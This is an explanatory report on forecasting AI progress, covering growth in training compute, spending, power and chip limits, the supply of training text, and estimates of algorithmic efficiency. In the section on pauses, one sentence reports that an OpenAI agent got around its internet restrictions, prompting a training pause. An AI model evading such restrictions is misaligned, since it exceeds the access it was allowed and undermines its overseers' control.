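Leading developers rarely publish their training compute. Depending on what they disclose, researchers can estimate it from the number of parameters (N) and training tokens (D), using the formula C ≈ 6ND, or from the hardware. The hardware estimate multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the running time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed actually achieved. According to Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips. Each H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the cluster could have delivered 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP at full speed. The model's training compute was about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which implies a utilisation of 40%.

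For many closed models, researchers have neither kind of information. Epoch AI estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, based on comments by its developer, Anthropic, that it cost a few tens of millions of dollars. The plausible range runs from 1.1 × 10²⁵ to 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a gap equal to about a year and a half of growth at 4.2x a year. For Claude Opus 4, Epoch AI estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP from the probable scale of related models, and it labels that figure speculative.

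No research organisation appears to have published training compute estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026, such as GPT-6 Astra, though informal guesses circulate. In July 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, by then a year old, as the largest known training run. If the trend has held, the largest run at the end of 2026 would use about 4 to 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but outsiders can't check this.

### What the growth consists of

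Training compute grows because developers buy more hardware, get more FLOP per dollar and train for longer. The first two rates below come from Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned. The other two come from Epoch AI's breakdown of the largest models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on the hardware of the largest clusters | 1.9x | 45% |
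| FLOP per dollar | 1.3x | 18% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53x | 30% |
| Utilisation | 1.1x | 7% |
| Product | 4.2x | 100% |

The product agrees with the 4.17x a year that Epoch AI measured directly. Some of that agreement is luck, since the rates describe different sets of models and only 22 models had data on utilisation. But counting chips instead of dollars gives a similar result. The number of chips per run grew 1.69x a year and the speed of each chip grew 1.41x, so clusters became 2.4x faster each year, compared with 2.5x from the first two rows of the table.

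In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found that the cost of a single training run has grown 2.4x a year since 2016 (95% confidence interval 2.0x to 3.1x). They charge each run only for the share of the hardware's life that it uses up, so longer runs cost more and the 2.4x rate already includes growth in run length. A forecaster who also multiplies by 1.53x counts that growth twice.

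Run length will probably stop growing first. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* considers runs much longer than a year unlikely, because a developer who starts later can use better chips and algorithms and may overtake a run still in progress. Epoch AI's report for Google DeepMind cites signs that frontier runs have already settled at about two months. Without longer runs, the product in the table falls from 4.2x to 2.7x a year, and compute takes 2.3 years to grow tenfold instead of 1.6. Starting from Grok 4, training compute would reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in mid-2031 instead of autumn 2029.

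Spending can't keep growing at its present rate for long either. The same report says that the compute for a frontier run was starting to cost hundreds of millions of dollars in 2025, and that the cost was rising 2.5x a year. Assume a run that cost $300 million in 2025:

years to $1 trillion = log(10¹² ÷ (3 × 10⁸)) ÷ log 2.5 ≈ 8.9

If costs kept growing at this rate, a training run would pass $1 trillion in about 2034. Starting from $1 billion would bring that date forward by only 1.3 years, and Cottier and colleagues' confidence interval gives a range of about 2033 to 2037. Five years after costs reached $1 trillion, a run would cost nearly $100 trillion, which is close to the world's current annual output. If neither spending nor run length could grow, growth in compute would depend mainly on FLOP per dollar. At 1.3x a year, a tenfold increase would take almost nine years.

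### Power, chips and latency

Even a developer with enough money needs electricity and chips, and has to make the chips work together. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI calculated the largest training run that each of these three constraints would allow by 2030. It also examined the supply of training data, the most uncertain of the four limits.

| Limit | Projected supply by 2030 | Largest training run (FLOP) |
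|---|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across many US sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Latency | Not applicable | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. That is 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, and about what growth of 4x a year would produce. Power would run short first, followed by chips.

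The power estimate starts from Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts per chip including cooling and other equipment. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, a switch to less precise 8-bit arithmetic to double the FLOP per watt, and runs to last three times as long, so power would have to rise only about 200-fold, to 6 gigawatts.

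To estimate the supply of power, the study projected that US data centres would grow from 40 GW to 90 GW by 2030 and that uses other than AI would take 60 GW. It then assumed that one company would get a third of the remaining 30 GW and put 80% of its share into one training run, or 8 GW. That is a small margin over the 6 GW required, which assumes longer runs. If runs stay at their present length, the requirement rises to about 17 GW, which is still within the study's range for training across many sites but twice its central estimate. Developers could pay for more power, since gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, but new transmission lines take about ten years, and the average wait for a US grid connection had reached five.

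Chip production depends on memory and packaging as well as on the factories that make the processors. The two million H100s expected in 2024 would have used only about 5% of the relevant production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. The shortages were in high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor quickly, and in packaging, which joins processor and memory. Epoch AI expected output to grow between 30% and 100% a year. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need almost 20 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped two million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026, twice as many as in the quarter before. Memory is still a constraint, and Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that its share of the cost of AI chip components rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63%.

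Latency, the unavoidable delay in each step of training, is a more distant limit. Each batch of text must pass through every layer of the model and back before the next batch can start. Larger models have more layers and need more tokens, so beyond some size a run would take too long even with unlimited chips. Spreading a run across the country adds little to the problem. Synchronising data centres around an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre takes 110 milliseconds, which still allows 240 million updates in 300 days. Epoch AI calculates that this is enough for a run of 6 × 10³¹ FLOP.

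The later report, *AI in 2030*, reaches similar conclusions from trends in cost and power. It projects a largest run of about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, on a cluster that costs $200 billion and draws about 10 GW. But Epoch AI doubts whether developers can organise runs much above a few gigawatts by then. Google DeepMind has an interest in the conclusion that scaling can continue, although the report states that its views are Epoch AI's own.

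### Spending and construction in 2026

Investment in 2026 has so far kept pace with these projections. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the largest technology companies invested $156.1 billion in the first quarter, close to the $155.1 billion Epoch AI had expected. It also gives a figure of over $1 trillion for 2027. In June, Epoch AI calculated that investment by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. The companies would then have to fund further growth by borrowing, drawing on savings or selling new shares.

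AI developers are increasing their budgets even faster. Epoch AI found in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute has grown 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Anthropic spent $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. If these rates continued, each company would be spending $1 trillion a year by about the end of 2028 or early 2029. These budgets cover all of a company's compute, so they would reach $1 trillion years before the cost of a single training run would.

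Construction also looks roughly on schedule. In November 2026 Epoch AI described SpaceX's Colossus 2, in Tennessee, as the world's largest AI data centre, and its September ranking put the site at about 946 MW. If the largest site's power capacity grew 2.1x a year, as power for frontier training has, it would reach 10 GW around the end of 2029. Epoch AI puts the up-front cost of a typical 1 GW data centre at $38 billion, so 10 GW would cost $380 billion at present prices. That is nearly twice the $200 billion given in *AI in 2030*, though the lower figure covers only the computing hardware.

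### Why the largest run has become a weaker index

Until 2025, each new GPT model used more training compute than the last, with growth of about a hundredfold per generation. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* estimates that a GPT-5 on that trend would have needed about 10²⁷ FLOP for pre-training. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5 very likely used less than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI had concentrated on reinforcement learning and other post-training with a smaller model. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he thought OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model.

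This shift saves compute only while reinforcement learning is a small part of the total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% as much compute as its pre-training. Increasing that tenfold would raise total training compute by about a third, and another tenfold increase would more than triple it. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but the prediction remains untested because there is no public estimate of the model's training compute.

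A developer's largest training run is also a poor measure of how much compute the developer has. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's data centres at the end of 2025 were equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, over a hundred times the size of Meta's cluster for Llama 3.1 405B. Running all of them for 72 days at the same utilisation would have delivered about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, eight times Grok 4's training compute. OpenAI needed most of that capacity for other work. Epoch AI reports that in 2024 the largest part of OpenAI's compute went to experiments, more than to either final training runs or answering users.

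Inference, or running models to answer users, takes a large share of compute everywhere. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on compute for research and training and $2.7 billion on inference. Companies have an economic reason to keep the two at a similar scale. Some evidence suggests that a model with ten times the training compute can match a smaller model's results with about a tenth of the inference compute. In Epoch AI's example, a company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could get the same results with 10 units on each, about a fifth of the total. By this argument, inference grows alongside training rather than replacing it. Demand for inference could still upset the balance. By an informal estimate in Epoch AI's newsletter, it has recently grown about 10x a year, while the number of tokens the world's chips can generate has grown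 3x to 4x a year.

Reinforcement learning also makes training compute harder to define, because much of the work is inference done during training. Two researchers can reach quite different totals for the same model if only one counts the compute used to generate training data. A company's total compute budget avoids this problem and is easier to find in financial reports, but it includes inference for users, which doesn't make new models more capable.

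### Whether growth must slow around 2030

The case for a slowdown is based on limits to the factors in the decomposition. Run length is close to its limit, and spending would have to keep multiplying from an already large base. Epoch AI notes that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, so a sharp acceleration in chip production would need "dramatic economic changes". Chip supply also limits growth. According to Epoch AI, a frontier run in 2025 used about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power, which was growing 2.3x a year. If runs stopped getting longer but their compute kept growing 4.2x a year, one run would use a fifth of all installed capacity by about 2029 and all of it before 2032. After that, training compute could grow no faster than the world's stock of chips.

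AI may earn enough to pay for further growth in training compute. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. Anthropic's grew from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. By August, their combined annualised revenue had reached about $105 billion. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) examines how Anthropic pays for its data centres and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. For the longer term, Epoch AI compares the cost of AI with the roughly $60 trillion a year that the world pays for labour. If AI could replace much of that labour, investing trillions of dollars would make economic sense.

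Revenue growth can postpone the slowdown by some years, but it also has a limit. If the two companies' combined revenue tripled every year, it would exceed the world's present wage bill by mid-2032. Training compute can therefore keep growing at its current rate beyond the early 2030s only if AI enlarges the economy itself, which assumes much of what a forecast of AGI is trying to establish. A forecaster who doesn't want to assume this should use 4x to 5x a year for the next few years and a lower rate afterwards. Even if spending stays on trend, growth will fall to 2.7x a year if training runs stop getting longer.

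Developers may also stop a run that they can afford. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks because of safety concerns, and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its post *Path to Astra* (2026). Press Trust of India reported that in September OpenAI paused further training of its most capable models after an agent got around its internet restrictions. Trend lines don't account for decisions like these, though Epoch AI lists regulation and other changes in how society coordinates AI development among the most credible reasons for a break in the trend. At 4.2x growth a year, a two-week delay reduces compute by only about 6%, which is less than the error in any estimate of a closed model's compute. A one-year halt would leave the largest run at about a quarter of its projected size.

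## Training data and whether it runs out

As compute grows, pre-training needs more text as well as more chips and power. Under the Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, the number of tokens rises with the square root of compute:

D = √(20C ÷ 6)

A hundred times more compute therefore calls for a model ten times larger, trained on ten times more tokens. If compute grows 4x to 5x a year, the number of training tokens needs to grow 2.0x to 2.2x a year.

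Datasets have grown somewhat faster than that. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) found growth of 2.4x a year across about 80 language models published between 2010 and 2024. Stanford's 2025 AI Index has datasets doubling every eight months, or growing 2.8x a year, according to Space War's *Training compute for notable AI models is doubling roughly every five months* (2026). Epoch AI's page about dataset trends gives 3.7x. From GPT-3 (300 billion tokens, May 2020) to Qwen3 (36 trillion, April 2025), growth was 2.6x a year. Datasets can grow faster than the Chinchilla rule implies because developers often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter.

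### How much text there is

Villalobos and colleagues, most of them at Epoch AI, first posted their paper in 2022 and rewrote it in 2024. The 2024 version estimates the stock of public human text in four steps:

1. Count the web pages in Google's index, about 250 billion (95% interval 100 billion to 1.2 trillion).
2. Multiply by the text on an average page, 7,000 bytes, and divide by 4 bytes per token. The central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation over the full ranges gives a median of 510 trillion, with an interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.
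3. Keep only the text that is good enough to train on, between 10% and 40% of the total.
4. Multiply by 2 to 5, because a model can usefully read the same text more than once.

Taking the geometric midpoint of the last two ranges gives about 320 trillion tokens. The summary of Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* estimates 300 trillion, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This "effective stock" already includes repetition, so a forecaster who adds repeated text as a way around the limit counts it twice.

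The researchers projected demand by averaging two estimates. One extends the historical growth in dataset size, and the other derives dataset size from projected compute using the formula above. The published median year for running out of data is 2028, with an 80% interval from 2026 to 2032. Simple division gives nearly the same answer. The largest datasets in 2024 held about 10 trillion tokens, 1.48 OOM short of 300 trillion. At 0.38 OOM a year, closing that gap would take 3.9 years, until about 2028.

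The 2022 version was much more pessimistic. *Will we run out of ML data?*, the post that announced it, projected that developers would exhaust high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. It estimated the stock of high-quality text at about 10 trillion tokens, assuming that half of it had to come from curated sources such as books and scientific papers. The date moved because researchers changed their minds about which text was usable. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web text could do better than curated collections, which raised the estimate fivefold, and training on the same text repeatedly added the factor of 2 to 5. In 2024, Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, more than the 2022 estimate of all high-quality text.

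### How overtraining changes the date

The 2028 date assumes that developers follow the Chinchilla rule. A developer who overtrains, meaning trains a smaller model on more text, runs out of text sooner and at lower compute. The compute in the last row below follows from C = 6ND with 300 trillion tokens. The other figures are Epoch AI's.

| Tokens per parameter | Compute when the stock runs out (FLOP) | Year |
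|---|---|---|
| 20 (Chinchilla rule) | 5 × 10²⁸ | 2028 |
| 100 (overtrained 5x) | 6 × 10²⁷ | 2027 |
| 2,000 (overtrained 100x) | 3 × 10²⁶ | 2025 |

Epoch AI's model of developers' profits suggests that overtraining by as much as 100x could make commercial sense. In practice, developers overtrain small models the most. Llama 3 8B exceeded the Chinchilla ratio by almost 100x, and Llama 3 70B by about 10x.

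A developer short of text can also enlarge the model while keeping the dataset the same. Epoch AI calculates that the gain levels off at the equivalent of about two orders of magnitude of ordinary scaling.

### Whether text has become the limit

The window that opens in 2026 has begun, but there is no public evidence that any developer has used the whole stock of about 300 trillion tokens. Qwen3 used 36 trillion, about an eighth of it. Epoch AI's table lists 150 trillion for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but that figure is doubtful because the table lists only 23 trillion for the smaller model released the same day. If training datasets grow 2.4x to 3.7x a year from Qwen3's size, they would reach 300 trillion tokens between the end of 2026 and autumn 2027. A closed developer with an undisclosed dataset may be closer to that limit.

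Elon Musk said in early 2025 that AI training had "exhausted basically the cumulative sum of human knowledge" the year before, according to TRT World's *Musk says all human knowledge for AI training already 'exhausted'*. The largest datasets disclosed by then held about 18 trillion tokens, 6% of Epoch AI's estimate of the supply. Musk could still be right about the best text. *FLUX* (2026), a paper on filtering web pages, notes that the widely used DCLM collection kept only 3.8 trillion tokens from 89 snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. That is about 3% of the 130 trillion tokens that Villalobos and colleagues estimate for Common Crawl, well below their range of 10% to 40% for the usable share. A looser filter would keep more, so DCLM's figure depends on its quality standard as well as on how much text exists.

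Researchers writing in 2026 disagree about how near the limit is. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, say that text will likely become the constraint on pre-training. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) says that limits on data quantity and quality are already "somewhat reducing the gains to scaling pre-training", but offers no measurement. Epoch AI's report on AI in 2030 judged that the data bottleneck could be overcome, but in January Epoch AI (2026) was still seeking funding to study whether data scarcity would become a constraint.

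Companies are paying more for good data. *大模型竞争进入下半场* (姚, 2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily, reports that Snorkel AI, which sells training sets built with experts, reached a valuation of over $3.5 billion after its revenue rose eighteenfold. This doesn't necessarily mean that web text is running out, because companies might buy specialist data to teach skills that web text doesn't.

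### Reading the same text again

In 2023 Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four passes over the same text were nearly as valuable as fresh text, with diminishing returns after that. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, tested this with models of 23 to 361 million parameters and up to 16 passes. They defined the value of a repeated token as

η = (U_eq − U) ÷ (D − U)

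U is the amount of unique text, D is the total number of tokens processed, and U_eq is the amount of fresh text that would give the same loss. A value of 1 means repeated text is as good as new, and 0 means it is worthless.

A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as an equal amount of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh tokens after four to five passes in models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes in models trained on 300 tokens per parameter. At that point, the text was worth about three times its length in fresh text in the first case and 5.5 times in the second, close to Epoch AI's multiplier of 2 to 5.

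Repeating the same text eventually harms a model. With 0.5 billion unique tokens, Chai and Xiong's fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes, and spending more compute beyond that point made the model worse. When the text was fixed, the best number of passes fell as models grew, from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. When the unique text grew in proportion to the model, the best number hardly changed.

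Training methods can reduce the harm from repeating data. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that strong weight decay, which pulls parameters toward zero during training, cut overfitting by about 70%. Xu and colleagues also trained the model to predict the next token with some earlier tokens hidden, and estimate that this helped as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) combined stronger regularisation with ensembling, which pools the predictions of several separately trained models, and got the same result with 5.17 times less data.

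These gains show that a developer can use more compute to make up for limited text. But Kim and colleagues measured their gains on 200 million tokens, and Qwen3's dataset is 180,000 times larger. Their scaling laws predict that the gain persists on larger datasets, though no published experiment has tested this near the scale of frontier models.

### Text written by AI

Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models generated 100 billion words a day in 2024, or 36.5 trillion a year. Training on such text could cause model collapse. 아시아경제's *더 배울 것 없는 AI, 인간 필요 없어질까*, a Korean news article, describes an experiment published in Nature in which researchers at Oxford, Cambridge and Toronto trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output. Within a few generations, the models produced gibberish. Each generation dropped rare cases as errors, so the next one learned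 from a narrower range of text.

Developers don't have to train this way. According to Villalobos and colleagues, mixing in human text and diversifying the synthetic text both reduce the problem. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) lists having a model rephrase existing web pages among the alternatives to repetition. Forethought adds that purely synthetic data often performs worse than a mixture that keeps some human text. So the collapse experiments, though good evidence against a closed loop, are weak evidence against using synthetic data as a supplement.

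### Images, video and private messages

Villalobos and colleagues count each image on the web, and each second of video, as about 30 tokens. That gives 300 trillion tokens of images and 1,350 trillion of video, which they conclude is not enough to prevent a shortage. Closed platforms and messaging apps hold perhaps another 2,000 trillion tokens of text, which would postpone the shortage by about a year and a half. Using this text would violate users' privacy on a large scale, and rival companies each control part of it.

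Large additions to the stock of training data delay exhaustion only briefly because demand grows exponentially. If demand grows 2.4x a year, doubling the stock adds less than ten months. Hiring people to write isn't a solution either. By one estimate, ten million people typing eight hours a day would produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

### Tasks with checkable answers

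Reinforcement learning needs a different kind of data: problems that come with a way to check the answer, such as software tests or a known result. The data doesn't have to include good solutions written by people, so a model can learn to do better than the people who set the problems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, for example, learned by playing against itself.

Forethought argues that reinforcement learning kept AI progress going in 2025 even though the shortage of good web text was slowing it. If so, a shortage of text can slow pre-training without slowing AI progress overall, but training tasks then become the scarce resource. Forethought considers the generalisation from reinforcement learning "fairly limited", so skill at coding problems that a program can check may not carry over to work that no program can check. In that case, developers would have to build training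 tasks for each kind of work separately.

### What a token count leaves out

*Scaling Down the Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that two datasets with the same number of tokens can differ substantially in diversity, redundancy, quality and relevance to the task. The order of the data also matters. When Chai and Xiong repeated each portion of a dataset several times in a row before moving on, the loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher than when they spread the repeats out, although every count was identical. Supply varies by language too. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (Stan, 2026), and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028.

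For AGI, the most important omission is probably coverage, meaning whether the data shows a skill at all. Forethought notes that code is abundant but little data demonstrates good research taste, the ability to judge which experiments are worth running. The web has plenty of finished work but much less on the decisions and abandoned attempts that led to it.

Long tasks are especially hard to cover with training data. Forethought suggests that 1,000 people in an occupation could record their screens and surroundings for four months, which would give about 300 years of experience. The recordings would cover most daily work very well, but they wouldn't contain a single year-long project from start to finish or show whether a decision made in the first month turned out to be right two years later. Adding more participants doesn't shorten that wait. Trends in token counts are therefore almost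 no help in predicting how soon AI will learn work with slow feedback.

### Why data growth hasn't produced an AGI date

Forecasting AGI from training data would require knowing how many tokens are enough to reach it, and no one has a sound way to estimate that number. Epoch AI's figure of 300 trillion tokens is an estimate of how much data exists. Developers could reach AGI before using all of it, or use all of it and still be far from AGI.

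The estimate limits how far a forecaster can extend one training recipe. Under the Chinchilla rule, there is enough public human text for a pre-training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a hundred times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grows 4.2x a year, the largest run would reach that level in autumn 2028. If a forecast requires more physical compute than this for pre-training, the forecaster has to explain where the additional data will come from.

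Few researchers expect the shortage to stop AI progress. In 2022 Epoch AI's staff estimated about a 20% chance that a lack of data would significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040. A year later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a 10% chance that scaling would stall for lack of data. Both estimates are opinions, and both predate the shift to reinforcement learning. Forethought now thinks that data bottlenecks might significantly delay the automation of AI research, depending on how well reinforcement learning generalises as developers scale it up.

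## Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by tracking how the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance changes from year to year. For example, if a model released in 2020 needed 10²² FLOP to reach a certain test score and one released in 2022 needed 10²¹, the requirement fell tenfold in two years, or 3.2x a year. Researchers call this a tenfold compute-equivalent gain, because a developer using the old methods would need ten times the compute to get the same result.

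### From image recognition to language models

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, applied this method to AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the wave of interest in neural networks. AlexNet's five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test images in the ImageNet collection. Hernandez and Brown trained later networks from public code and measured the compute each needed to match that score. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet. It made 22 times fewer passes over the images, and each pass took half the computation. They estimate that the compute required halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of about 1.7x a year. Hardware improving at the rate of Moore's law would have improved 11x over the same seven years.

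The 44x efficiency gain depends on how it is measured. AlexNet had almost reached its final score after 62 of its 90 passes through the training data, and stopping there would have reduced the gain to 30x. Changing how the learning rate fell during training often raised a newer network's measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Progress also varied by task. In machine translation, the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell by a factor of 61 in three years.

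Hernandez and Brown thought their method underestimated progress, because it measures gains only after some system has the ability in question. They guessed that scaling up an older game-playing program to match AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, could have taken a thousand times more compute than AlphaGo used. Nobody tried this, so no dataset includes that gain. In a section they label speculative, they multiplied the 300,000-fold growth in the largest training runs from 2012 to 2018 by a 25-fold efficiency gain to estimate a 7.5-million-fold rise in effective compute. Cotra took her rate of algorithmic progress from their work, and that rate turned out to be too slow.

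Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the standard estimate for language models in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 with known losses on standard text datasets. Few of the models had equal losses, so they fitted one formula to all of them. They used the Chinchilla formula without its loss floor, and modified it so that a model's parameters and tokens count for more the later the model came out.

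L = A / (N × e^(nt))^α + B / (D × e^(dt))^β

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, n is the yearly rate at which parameters become more effective, and d is the same rate for tokens. Because compute is proportional to N × D, the two rates add up, and the compute needed for a fixed loss halves every ln 2 ÷ (n + d) years. The fitted halving time was 8.4 months (95% interval 4.5 to 14.3), which means compute efficiency grew 2.7x a year (1.8x to 6.3x). Pooling the ten versions of the formula with the best predictions gave a similar median of 7.8 months but a wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months, or 1.6x to 256x a year.

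Extending the trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms were equivalent to a 22,000-fold increase in compute, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. Ho and colleagues warn that their data contain no direct example of a saving even half that large. They also note that newer models usually had both more compute and better algorithms, so the two effects are hard to separate. Their method also can't distinguish better data from better use of data.

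### Estimates from benchmarks

Later estimates use test scores instead of loss, and most are higher than the earlier ones. Any one benchmark is too hard for early models and too easy for later ones, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of ability. It then estimated how much ability rises with compute when the algorithms stay the same, and attributed the rest of the improvement to algorithms.

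Anson Ho, who co-wrote both papers, reports an estimate of 6x a year for algorithmic progress, with a range from 2x to 50x, in *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 Epoch AI newsletter. A different statistical method gave 20x. Direct comparison of models with similar ability gave a central estimate of 10x, with a range from 2x to 400x. The ranges are wide because few models can be used to isolate the effect of compute. The main estimate of 6x bases that effect on only 12 models, all from Meta's Llama families.

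*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, groups models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, it fits a line through the models that reached that level with less compute than any before them. Across score levels, the compute required fell by a median of 16x a year, and by about 60x a year in an average weighted by the author's judgement.

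Individual lines ranged from 2x to 30,000x a year, and some were based on two models. Epoch AI gives an extreme example of what can go wrong. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Extending that monthly rate over a year gives a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million. The MIRI post's conclusion is more cautious than its title, with a best guess of 20x and an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

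He also states that he measured catch-up progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an earlier model falls. Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from the first. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with about 3% of its training compute, not counting the compute used to train BERT itself. The first developer to build AGI will have no more capable model to copy, so forecasting AGI requires the frontier rate. Measuring that rate would require someone to train a very large model with outdated methods, which developers have no reason to do.

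*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) finds that the compute required for modest levels of capability fell by up to 8,000x over the period studied. But at the frontier, compute grew nearly 5,000x, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field added only 7.5x. Developers also differed by up to 61x in how much compute they needed for the same capability, whereas the 2024 formula assumes that everyone has equally good algorithms at any given date. Parker Whitfill argues that this assumption biases the estimate, and Anson Ho concedes that true growth could be as much as nine times slower than his paper found.

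*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives another reason to doubt a single high rate. It uses about 7,000 versions of models to estimate the best score that developers could expect from a given amount of pre-training compute. On four of six benchmarks, a curve fitted to earlier models still described later ones well, but in mathematics the attainable score kept rising. The curves could also be stable because models were close to a benchmark's maximum score, so they don't prove that algorithms stopped improving. But the results suggest that recent gains have been uneven, which an average over many benchmarks hides.

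### Gains that depend on scale

Most of these estimates assume that an innovation saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Suppose instead that a new method saves more in larger runs:

| Old method | New method, same performance | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | 5 × 10²¹ FLOP | 2x |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10x |

The method multiplies effective compute by two in small runs and by ten in large ones, so no single multiplier works at every scale. A forecaster who tested it only in small runs would count a run of 10²⁵ FLOP as 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, a fifth of the true figure of 10²⁶. One who tested it only in large runs would overestimate what a small laboratory could do with it.

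A method that saves more compute at larger scales can also look like continuing algorithmic progress. If developers adopt the method and then enlarge their runs from 5 × 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP at 4.2x a year, the compute saving over the old method grows from 2x to 10x in a little over five years. Someone comparing each year's models with the old method would measure algorithmic progress of about 35% a year, although nobody had invented anything new since.

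Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found evidence that much of the measured progress depends on scale. They retrained older and newer language models at small scale, with up to 29 million parameters. The most important comparison was between the LSTM, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which processes a whole passage in parallel. In the smallest runs, the modern Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach the same loss. At a lower loss, which takes more compute to reach, it needed 29 times less. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute levels gives a difference of about 77 times.

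Most of the other changes they tested, such as better optimisers and normalisation, saved less than 2x each. The savings also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7x, but all the changes together, including the switch to the Transformer, saved only 7.9x in small runs.

For a run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct the total gain over the LSTM like this:

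352 (switch to the Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla's balance of size and data) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,360

The Transformer and the Chinchilla correction make up 88% of the total efficiency gain on a logarithmic scale, and both save more compute as runs get larger. The total equals 2.1x a year from 2012 to 2023, and is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000x in the 2024 estimate. Better data, better tokenisers or errors in the extrapolation might explain the difference.

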